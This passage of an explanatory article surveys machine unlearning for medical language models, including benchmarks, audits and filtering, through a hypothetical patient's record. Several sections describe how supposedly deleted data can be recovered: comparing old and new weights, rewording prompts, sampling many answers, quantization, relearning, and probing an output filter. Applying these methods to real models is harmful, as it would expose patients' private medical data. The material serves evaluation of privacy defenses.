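Wu and colleagues first tried to obscure the difference between the models by adding unrelated text to the retraining data. Adding ten times as much text as they had deleted more than doubled the cost of training, but recovery of the deleted text fell only slightly and stayed well above recovery from the old model alone.

The researchers then added random noise to every training step. Enough noise reduced the attack's success to roughly what it achieved using the old model alone. But the new model performed barely better on the retained data than the pretrained model had before any fine-tuning, so the hospital would have lost nearly everything it gained from training on its records.

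Approximate unlearning methods, which need less compute than exact retraining, also weakened the attack, mostly because they damaged the model. On a set of invented author biographies, comparing the old and new models recovered 12.0% of the deleted answers after exact retraining and between 7.3% and 9.0% after six approximate methods. Using the old model alone recovered 7.0%. The approximate method that damaged the model least also leaked the most.

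These defenses change only the new model, so none of them could have brought recovery below the rate possible with the old model alone. In the medical test, the attacker would still have recovered 14 records against a perfect defense.

A stronger certificate doesn't prevent the attack either. Exact retraining meets the definition with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$ and is still vulnerable, because the definition considers only the new model by itself. Sarmasarkar and colleagues likewise designed their audit for someone who sees only the unlearned model. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* extends certification to a whole series of released models, so that even an observer who keeps all of them can hardly tell unlearning from retraining. But it still uses exact retraining as the standard, so it can't guarantee more protection than retraining gives.

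### When retraining is enough

The attacker needs the start of the record and token probabilities from both models. If the weights were published, saved copies of both versions provide the probabilities. If the model was behind a website, the attacker must have recorded the old model's probabilities for the right prefix before the deletion, which is possible only if the service revealed them. An attacker with a target in mind could have done this while trying to extract the record earlier.

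Retraining fully protects a secret from anyone who uses the model afterward if the old weights never left the hospital, nobody saved the old model's outputs, and the forget set included every record that held the secret. For a genome, that includes relatives' records. Retraining can't undo an extraction that has already happened.

If the hospital has published the weights, retraining protects the removed record only from people who have the new version but not the old one. It doesn't change downloaded copies or the models that others have built from them. Publishing the new weights also lets anyone who kept the old ones compare the two versions for information about the record. The hospital could instead offer the new model through a service that returns text without probabilities. That would make the comparison much harder, but anyone with an old copy could still extract whatever that copy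 reveals by itself.

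## Changing the weights so that a model forgets a patient

Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights of a hospital's existing model until the model behaves, as nearly as possible, as if it had never trained on the forget set. This takes far less computation than retraining. Making the model forget some records while keeping everything else is difficult because both depend on the same weights.

Most methods combine the two aims in one formula. Leaving out an optional term that keeps the weights near their old values, Xu and colleagues write it as

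$$J(\theta) = \lambda_f L_f(\theta) + \lambda_r L_r(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss $L_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and the retain loss $L_r$ is low when it does well on the retain set. The developer chooses $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$, which set how much each loss counts. The program then reduces $J$ step by step, as in ordinary training.

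### Running the training step backwards

Training raised the probability of "tuberculosis" after Anna Berg's name. Gradient ascent, the simplest way to undo this, moves every weight in the direction opposite to a training step. Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to a text $y$ after a prompt $x$, and let $L(D, \theta)$ be the average of $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over a set of records $D$. Gradient ascent maximizes $L(D_f, \theta)$, where $D_f$ is the forget set, the records that the model should forget.

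Used alone, gradient ascent soon wrecks the model. The loss has no upper limit, so training can always raise it further, for example by lowering a probability from one in a million to one in a billion. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the updates don't shrink once the model has forgotten a record. In a simple classifier, their size is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true answer, so they grow as the model forgets and are largest when nothing is left to forget. In the paper's experiments, the model briefly moved closer to one retrained without the data, then began to write gibberish. A developer could stop before that happens, but the right moment varied from task to task.

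Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set $D_r$:

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = -L(D_f, \theta) + L(D_r, \theta)$$

KL minimization instead holds the model's predictions on the retain set close to those of the original model, $p_0$:

$$L_{\text{KL}}(\theta) = -L(D_f, \theta) + \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{s \in D_r}\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i=2}^{|s|} \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid s_{<i}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{<i})\big)$$

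Here $|D_r|$ is the number of retained records, $|s|$ is the number of tokens in record $s$, and $s_{<i}$ is the part of $s$ before token $i$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, measures how far the prediction $q$ departs from $p$ across all possible tokens $v$, and is zero when they agree. Gradient difference uses only the probability of the true next token, while KL minimization is meant to preserve the whole prediction.

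Both methods keep the unlimited first term, so both can still collapse. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested them on a model that had learned about 200 invented authors. After two passes of KL minimization, the model answered a question about one author's plans with "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". With gradient difference, the damage was greater for subjects closer to the deleted material. Answers about the other invented authors deteriorated fastest, answers about real authors deteriorated more slowly, and general knowledge stayed almost the same.

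In a hospital, gradient difference can also make the model memorize the remaining patients' records more strongly, because its second term trains the model on those records again.

### Making the push fade

Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push on a record as the model forgets it. Its forget loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta\,|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_f} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

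where $|D_f|$ is the number of examples in the forget set and $\beta$, a positive number, controls how quickly the push fades. The loss can't fall below zero. Each training step equals the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + p_0(y \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so $W$ is 1. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ falls to about 0.02 once the probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

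Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test from the TOFU benchmark that compares an unlearned model with a retrained one. When they removed 20 of the 200 authors, only NPO with a retain loss produced a model that was statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one and kept most of its abilities. Increasing the weight on the retain loss also improved forgetting at first, but too much weight made it worse. They suspect the initial improvement occurred because the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent, wrong answers like those of a model that never saw the record.

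NPO's weakness is that it measures how far a probability has fallen, regardless of how high it remains. If the model originally gave Anna Berg's diagnosis a probability of 0.9, a hundredfold drop leaves 0.009. By then NPO has almost stopped lowering the probability, but the diagnosis would still appear about once in every 110 samples. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) likewise found that gradient ascent removed the targeted data more strongly than NPO did.

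*Simplicity Prevails* (2024) blames NPO's reliance on the original model and proposes SimNPO, which leaves that model out:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta\,|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_f} \log\left(1 + e^{\gamma}\, p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so the formula uses the average probability per token for both long and short answers. A higher $\gamma$ requires stronger forgetting, though developers often set it to zero. The formula doesn't keep the model near its starting point. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that SimNPO often drifted far from the original model and lost much of its usefulness, even with a retain loss.

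### Scrambling the model's internal signals

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets these activations, and the output probabilities change as a result. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU to remove knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

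The developer picks a layer and a random direction, then minimizes

$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} \left\| h_\theta(x) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \frac{\alpha}{|D_r|}\sum_{x \in D_r} \left\| h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \right\|^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the chosen layer's activation for the text $x$, $h_0(x)$ is the original model's activation for it, $u$ is the random direction (a vector of length 1), $c$ sets how far along it to push, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the retain set. The double bars with the exponent mean squared distance. The first term drives the activations for Anna Berg's record toward the same meaningless point every time, so the later layers have nothing useful to work with. The second holds the activations for other records in place.

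*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that the developer has to tune the layer, the strength of the push and the set of weights that may change. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that scales the push to the size of each record's original activations. Whatever the settings, RMU protects only the kinds of text that the retain set covers. It also leaves the layers after the chosen one unchanged, so anything they have memorized may still be there, suppressed only because no signal brings it out.

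A scrambled response can even reveal that a record was deleted, because a model that had never seen Anna Berg's file would respond as it does to any other unfamiliar file. Xu and colleagues report a comparison on the TOFU data in which gradient difference strongly suppressed the deleted material but did poorly on privacy, because the resulting model behaved so differently from one trained without the material. When the scoring left out privacy, the ranking reversed in favor of gradient difference.

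### A benchmark built from patient notes

Patients with the same disease have more in common than invented authors do, so *AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026) builds its benchmark from 8,820 de-identified patient notes from published case reports. For each patient, a language model wrote four factual questions about something in the note and four reasoning questions that require combining at least two findings, for a total of 70,560 question-answer pairs. Three other models judged a sample of 1,000 pairs and approved 97.6%.

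The researchers trained Llama 3-8B on the notes for one pass, then fine-tuned it for three passes on six of each patient's eight questions, holding back one of each kind. They then applied RMU, gradient difference, KL minimization and SimNPO to the fine-tuned model to remove 5% to 25% of the patients. For the last three methods, they changed only the weights of the seventh layer.

Their utility score measures how well the model answers questions about retained patients. It is the harmonic mean of five scores: word overlap with the correct answer, exact token matches, similarity of meaning, factual consistency and variety of wording. A harmonic mean is low if any one of its parts is low. The forgetting score is the harmonic mean of 1 minus each of the first four scores, measured on questions about the removed patients. Gibberish gets a high forgetting score because it has nothing in common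 with the correct answer, so the researchers also report a degradation score, the share of answers that are just one token repeated.

The leakage score looks for medical terms from the patient's note, the question and the correct answer:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{total weight of the keywords that appear in the model's answer}}{\text{total weight of all the keywords}}$$

A keyword has a higher weight if it is closely tied to the disease or appears often. Suppose Anna Berg's keywords are "tuberculosis" with a weight of 1.2, and "fever" and "antibiotic" with weights of 1.1 each. An answer that mentions only tuberculosis scores 1.2/3.4, or 35%.

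### Forgetting random patients

When patients were chosen at random, no method made the model forget them while keeping it reliably usable. The table gives leakage and degradation for the smallest and largest deletions, with results for factual questions before the slash and for reasoning questions after it.

| Method | Leakage, 5% removed | Degraded answers, 5% removed | Leakage, 25% removed | Degraded answers, 25% removed |
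|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 14.3% / 25.6% | 0.2% / 0% | 14.5% / 25.3% | 0.4% / 0% |
| SimNPO | 14.3% / 24.8% | 0.2% / 0% | 14.4% / 23.1% | 0.4% / 0% |
| Gradient difference | 14.3% / 26.0% | 0.2% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| KL minimization | 0.7% / 1.5% | 64.2% / 33.4% | 0% / 0% | 99.7% / 99.7% |

RMU and SimNPO kept the utility score above 0.9 on factual questions and above 0.75 on reasoning questions, but their forgetting scores stayed below 0.15. KL minimization scored above 0.9 for forgetting and close to zero for utility. Gradient difference kept the model useful for deletions of up to 15% but collapsed beyond that.

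The 14% leakage is probably close to what the model leaked before unlearning. Three different methods gave an identical 14.3% on factual questions at the smallest deletion, which would be unlikely if each had removed something. A perfect answer to one question uses only a few of the terms in a whole note, so even a model that had forgotten nothing would score far below 100%. Some of the matches may just be words repeated from the question. Davoudi and colleagues give no leakage figure for the original model or for a retrained one, either of which would have settled whether unlearning reduced the leakage.

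After RMU and SimNPO, the model also revealed facts about removed patients when asked the questions the researchers had held back, and they conclude that a patient's information stays accessible through new questions. This is unsurprising, because the two methods had barely made the model forget the answers to the old questions. The model also may not have been answering from memory. The fine-tuning template placed the patient's note before each question, and if the test prompts did the same, the model could have read the answer there. The paper's outline of the leakage test shows only the question as input, but the questions contain no names, so for many of them it is hard to see how the model could tell which of thousands of patients was meant. Asking the same questions about patients who were never in the training data would show how much the model remembered.

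### When the forgotten patients share a disease

Results changed when all the removed patients had the same disease. As the researchers removed more cancer patients, RMU's forgetting score rose from below 0.2 to about 0.6, and its leakage on reasoning questions fell from 24.6% to 12.7%. But the utility score for the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 to 0.37 with both RMU and SimNPO. For patients with other diseases, the score stayed between 0.90 and 0.95.

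The deletions were larger than the percentages suggest. Removing 25% of all patients meant removing 2,205 of the 2,669 with cancer, which left 464. A model retrained without those 2,205 would know less about cancer in general, but it should still answer the questions about the 464 well because it would have trained on them. The drop to 0.37 is therefore mostly damage from the unlearning. RMU seems to have weakened the model's answers about cancer patients in general, with little distinction between removed and remaining patients.

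Smaller deletions also did harm. When RMU was used to remove 441 cancer patients, the model forgot very little, yet utility for the remaining cancer patients was already lower than for everyone else. Patients with infectious and immune diseases fared somewhat better. Across the range of deletions, utility for retained patients fell from about 0.87 to 0.62 with RMU and from 0.84 to 0.53 with SimNPO. Gradient difference and KL minimization reduced utility to near zero for retained patients with the same disease.

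Davoudi and colleagues warn that deletion requests could worsen care for patients who never made one. Their utility score is weak evidence for this, because it measures how well the model recalls facts about patients it trained on. A hospital might want to lose some of that recall, but it needs to know whether the model still works for new patients.

### Disease coding for new patients

In *REMEDI*, Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) trained two medical language models, BioLinkBERT and BioBERT, on 30,257 intensive-care records. The models used information available at admission to predict which of ten common conditions a patient had. The researchers then removed some records and tested the models on 6,325 others. In one test, half of the 128 removed records resembled records that stayed, for example in the patients' demographics.

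These are the BioLinkBERT results for that test. The first three columns give the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The membership score runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means an attacker can't tell removed records from unseen ones.

| Model | New patients | Removed patients | Retained patients | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
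| Original | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Retrained | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| SCRUB | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model here as well. Adding a retain loss, which turns gradient ascent into a weighted form of gradient difference, prevented this. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate a deliberately poor model on the forget set and a good one on the rest. SCRUB alternates between moving away from the original model's predictions on the forget set and preserving them elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues consider SCRUB the best compromise. With BioBERT, it was the only method that stayed close to retraining as deletions grew to 5% of the training records.

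So unlearning doesn't have to make a model worse for new patients, at least when a hospital removes 128 records out of 30,000 and the task is to recognize ten common conditions. It is much less clear whether SCRUB removed anything. The original model's membership score was already 0.04, so there was almost no trace for any method to erase, and the model ruined by gradient ascent got the same score. After SCRUB, the model's F1 on the removed patients was slightly higher than before. The benchmark is a good test of damage, but it can test forgetting only on a model that has memorized its patients.

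### When the record is already gone

Every method so far needs the forget set, because the program has to run Anna Berg's record through the model to work out which way to move the weights. A hospital that has already deleted her file, perhaps at her own request, can no longer do this. Keeping a copy of every deleted file for later unlearning would defeat the purpose of deleting it.

One option is to create a substitute forget set. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe work in which a language model wrote forget sets on biosecurity and on a work of fiction that performed almost as well as sets chosen by experts. This method depends on another model having information about the subject, and other models do not have a private medical history. The hospital could instead prompt its own model for everything it can produce about Anna Berg and use the output as the forget set,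 but this would miss whatever the prompts failed to extract.

In *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) prepare for the problem while the training data is still available. Their models predict a person's age group or visible traits from a photograph of the face. The developer computes a list of numerical features for each training photo, averages them for each person and stores the averages in a memory outside the model. To make a prediction, the system finds the stored averages most similar to the new photo's features, blends them and adds the blend to those features.

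When someone asks to leave, the developer deletes that person's entry and trains the model for one more pass, using the retained photos and one picture of the person that was not in the original training data. This pass lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer for that picture when the memory is switched off, but trains the model to answer correctly when the memory is on. The procedure therefore also teaches the model from a new photo of the person who is leaving.

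The results depend on the measure used. After five people were removed from a collection of family photos, a membership inference attack on the new model scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. But the model's accuracy score on their photos was 82.0, close to the original model's 86.2 and far above a retrained model's 50.9. On a collection of celebrity photos, also with five people removed, the accuracy score was 50.5, almost the same as the retrained model's 50.1, but the attack scored 0.40. A score that far below 0.5 can also reveal members, because an attacker can reverse the guesses.

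The method was up to 54.8 times faster than retraining, not counting the time to build the memory. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the stored averages are sensitive, and they did not test whether someone could reconstruct a face from them. They removed at most 50 people and tested only image models. To use the method on a finished model, a developer must first build the memory and connect it.

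The approach requires a fresh sample from the person who wants to be forgotten. Anna Berg could supply one for a genomic model, because her genome hasn't changed and a laboratory can sequence it again. She would, however, have to disclose her genetic data a second time to have it removed. She couldn't supply one for a model trained on her medical notes, because she can't recreate ten years of visit notes in her doctors' words.

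## Testing whether unlearned information is gone

If an unlearned model no longer gives Anna Berg's diagnosis, it may have lost the information or only stopped expressing it. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) call these outcomes removal and suppression. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and RMU as suppression. But they discuss growing evidence that methods meant to remove information mostly suppress it, and leave open whether true removal is achievable. Suppression may be enough to keep a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions, but data protection law may require removal.

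Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. Let $Y$ be the true answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If Anna had had asthma instead of tuberculosis, the unlearned weights should not differ in any predictable way. The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess.

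A refusal doesn't show that a diagnosis is gone from a model's weights, because a model trained to answer "I don't know" will do so either way. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), simple changes to the prompts raised accuracy on supposedly unlearned material by up to 1,750%. For a similar reason, Davoudi and colleagues held back some questions about each patient. Auditors can go further by sampling many answers, altering the weights or training the model again.

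### Sampling many answers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, score the most revealing of $k$ sampled answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

$S_j$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully answer $j$ reveals the truth, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over repeated sampling. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the earlier one for repeated sampling. The auditor needs the true answers but only ordinary access to the model.

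One test used a small Llama model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors and then unlearned some of them. A second model judged whether each response implied the correct answer.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
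| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting. NPO's rise from 0.206 to 0.745 is weaker support for this than it seems, because the retrained model reached 0.622 without training on the authors it was asked about. Its correct answers must have been guesses, which are easy when a question has few plausible answers, such as an author's field of study. At 128 answers, only the gap between an unlearned model and the retrained model is evidence of remaining memory. That gap is about 0.12 for NPO and 0.21 for gradient difference.

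Leakage also depended heavily on a setting called top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. With $p = 0.2$, taking more samples revealed almost nothing new about the authors. A hospital could enforce a low value in its own service, but anyone with the weights can choose a higher one.

RULE, the proposed remedy, samples answers during unlearning, adds the revealing ones to the forget set and repeats the process. It cut leakage on TOFU almost to zero without lowering the score on retained authors. It helped less on news articles, scoring 0.50 at 16 answers compared with 0.77 for NPO. The near-zero result is also suspicious, because a model that had never learned about the authors would sometimes guess correctly. An attacker who notices that a model avoids one plausible diagnosis could infer that the diagnosis is true.

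### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that this can bring back unlearned text. Using quantization as a test requires the weights but no training data or special prompts. A hospital could also bring back the text by accident if it quantizes a model to fit on a smaller computer.

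With $N$ bits per weight, quantization rounds each weight $w$ to

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\max|w|$ is the largest absolute value in a group of weights. If that value is 8, the step $\Delta$ is 1 at 4 bits and 0.0625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 3.2 to 3.3. At 4 bits both values round to 3, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 3.19 and 3.31, so it survives. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation and notes that the old and new weights are likely to round to the same value when the change is smaller than half a step. Unlearning methods that protect a model's other abilities tend to make small changes, so 4-bit rounding can leave the unlearned model almost identical to the rounded original.

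The table shows how closely, on a scale from 0 to 100, each model's continuations matched the Harry Potter text it was supposed to forget.

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| KL minimization | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 |

Across the methods that used a retain loss, the average share of the targeted knowledge that remained rose from 21% to 83% after the weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. The retrained model's score barely moved, so rounding doesn't introduce the text. The high scores for NPO and KL minimization are therefore strong evidence that the books were still in the weights. For gradient difference, the 4-bit score is only slightly above the retrained model's, so most of it could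 reflect ordinary word overlap.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by making larger changes to the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. This lowered NPO's 4-bit score from 66.0 to zero, but the method was sensitive to its settings, and in one case the model's score on a general factual test fell from 6.7 to zero. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes a newer method, MASC, which scored 0.87 on books and 5.79 on news after 4-bit rounding. Both scores are lower than the rounded retrained models' scores in the earlier study, so unlearning can survive this particular test.

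### Training the model on related text

Brief further training can also restore unlearned information, even if the new text doesn't contain it. Hu, Fu and colleagues call this benign relearning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024). The tester needs either the weights or a service that fine-tunes the model for customers, but doesn't need the original model.

In one experiment, a model unlearned an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel that it had memorized. Training it on general facts about the main characters brought its continuations closer to the original again, and some were verbatim. In another, researchers used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn ten authors from the TOFU dataset, then trained it on questions about those authors that left out certain book titles. After light unlearning, the model recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Stronger unlearning made them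 harder to recover.

Hu and colleagues explain the effect with lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", and it began to supply "Mark" again. It did so in all the test prompts with seven repetitions of the pair in the original lists, in 23% with three, and in none with one. Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them. Similarly, a diagnosis that doctors copied beside Anna's name in ten notes would probably be easier to recover than one they mentioned once.

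In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that similar sentence structure does more than a shared topic to bring back unlearned information. They made a model forget the names of ten TOFU authors, then trained it on one of two sets of questions. One set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained requests for different authors' names, worded like the requests for the forgotten ones. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered none of the forgotten names, while training on the second quickly brought them back.

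This happens because each answer consists of a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Unlearning suppressed the phrase more than the name, so training on the same phrase restored the model's ability to give the name. Yoon and colleagues also reexamined an earlier benchmark in which relearning had seemed to depend on a text's topic, and found that the more relevant texts had received more training steps. When they equalized the steps, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as text about the series did.

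This result is worrying for hospitals because their notes follow templates. Routinely updating a model on new patients' notes could restore an old patient's unlearned diagnosis, and a filter that looks for mentions of the old patient would not catch it.

The proposed remedy, syntactic diversification, is to paraphrase the forget set before unlearning. The researchers had GPT-4o reword the questions, which cut their structural similarity to the relearning set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrases, none of the relearning they tried brought the names back. Unlearning also took fewer steps and did less damage to the model, whose average score on retained authors rose from 0.16 to 0.31. But these figures come from short questions about names, and long clinical notes have many more fixed phrases to vary.

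*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found that a model's internal activations still carried information that didn't appear in its outputs. Its method, PARS, trains the model to prevent a probe from reading that information in the activations. PARS outperformed existing methods against relearning, repeated sampling, membership inference and adversarial prompts. But a probe's failure doesn't prove that the information has been removed. Deeb and Roger point out that probes fail on models unlearned with RMU, although other attacks can still extract the information.

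### Whether the test supplied the answer

When a test recovers a fact that a model was meant to unlearn, the fact may have stayed in the weights, but the test may also have supplied it, or the model may have inferred it from information it was allowed to keep. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed how easily a test can teach a model the answers. The model Phi-1.5 was released before the TOFU benchmark existed, so it can't have memorized TOFU's fictional authors. Yet after the researchers trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, it did significantly better on questions about the others. An auditor who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that the facts had survived unlearning.

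The answer format can also make a test's results misleading. An optimized prompt raised one unlearned model's accuracy on a biology test to 53.9% when the model only had to pick a letter, but to just 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Random guessing among four choices gives 25%.

Deeb and Roger tried to ensure that retraining a model on some facts would not teach it the others, so they chose facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as random birth years for invented people. They taught a model these facts, applied unlearning to all of them, retrained it on four-fifths and tested it on the rest. As a control, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned any of the birth years. The control model scored at most 31.2% on the held-out facts, so the retraining itself taught it very little about them.

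Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after this retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts that models had learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% for every method tested. For the birth years, which the model had learned in fine-tuning, it was high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. If the original model got nearly every answer right, guessing alone would produce a rate of 25% to 31%, so retraining recovered little after those two methods. This is encouraging for a hospital that used patient records only in fine-tuning, though the TOFU experiments revived facts that models had also learned in fine-tuning.

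A control model lets an auditor separate the three explanations. Suppose a control that never trained on any of the deleted records names 20% of the diagnoses correctly before the test and 30% after it, while the unlearned model names 75% after the same test. A model can infer the first 20%, the test added the next 10 percentage points, and the remaining 45 points are evidence that information stayed in the weights. The subtraction is only approximate, because the same diagnosis can be both stored in the weights and possible to infer.

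The ideal control is a model retrained without the forget set. Qiu and colleagues note that outside auditors often can't build one for a large language model because they lack access to the developer's training data. A hospital that could build a control for every deletion could deploy that control and wouldn't need the unlearned model. Controls are therefore most useful for validating an unlearning method on a trial group of patients before the hospital relies on the method for others.

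Even a well-controlled test can prove that information remains but not that it is gone. Deeb and Roger warn that a model might pass with each fact still hidden in a different place, because training on some facts would not expose the others.

### Proving that a deletion took place

A patient may also want proof that the developer carried out the deletion, but the same weights can result with or without her record. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show how a dishonest developer could exploit this. Ordinary training changes the weights by an average over a small batch of $b$ records:

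$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{\partial L(x_i, w_t)}{\partial w}$$

Here $w_t$ denotes the weights at step $t$, $\eta$ is the step size and $L(x_i, w_t)$ is the loss on record $x_i$. Suppose Anna's record would move a certain weight by 0.3 and another patient's would move it by 0.1. Their average is 0.2, so they produce the same step as two other records that would each move it by 0.2.

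A developer can search for such substitutes for every batch that contained Anna's record, then write a training log that leaves her out but leads to almost the same weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and demonstrated it on standard models and datasets. The developer could then claim to have unlearned Anna's record without changing the model at all. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure, so an auditor has to check what the developer did.

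*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) replies that current forgeries are easy to detect because the substitute batches don't reproduce the original steps closely enough. This check works well if the auditor can recompute the steps from a log, but it doesn't help an auditor who has only the weights. If the weights still produce Anna's diagnosis, an extraction test can expose the leak even when the forged log is convincing.

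To verify the procedure, an auditor needs a training log that the developer can't rewrite and evidence that the computation followed it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, describes ways to provide both. A hash chain gives each log entry a short code calculated from the data and the previous entry, so the auditor can detect later edits. Protected hardware can show that the training program ran unaltered. A succinct cryptographic proof lets the auditor check the computation without repeating it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes zero-knowledge versions that also keep the weights secret, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defenses against two known forging methods.

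The value of such a proof depends on the procedure it certifies. Proof that a hospital retrained a SISA shard without Anna's record shows that the record played no part in the new shard, but proof that the hospital ran NPO doesn't show that the information is gone.

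## Blocking, recalling or destroying a model, and what the law requires

A hospital that can't prove it has removed Anna Berg's diagnosis from its model can leave it in the weights and control what reaches the user. It can add an output filter, a separate program that reads each answer and blocks any that break a rule. The developer can train the model itself to refuse certain requests. The hospital can also limit who uses the model and how often.

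### A chatbot that couldn't say a name

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT ended any chat that contained the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also ended the chat. That prompt doesn't contain the name, so the filter was probably checking ChatGPT's output as well as the user's input.

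OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a reprinted New York Times report. The company soon unblocked that name but left others blocked, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had named Hood among the people found guilty in a bribery case, although his lawyers said he had reported the bribes. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI filtered out another man's name, Guido Scorza, in response to his deletion request under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. OpenAI would not comment on individual cases.

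A name filter affects everyone who shares the name, and it can also leak information about a patient. Suppose a hospital's chatbot breaks off only at the names of people who asked for deletion. If it shows an error message at "Anna Berg", that confirms she was a patient there. A narrower filter that stops her name only when "tuberculosis" appears beside it would be worse, because it could reveal her diagnosis. An attacker could ask the chatbot to repeat "Anna Berg has asthma" and then "Anna Berg has tuberculosis", and see which sentence the filter stops.

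### The same fact in other words

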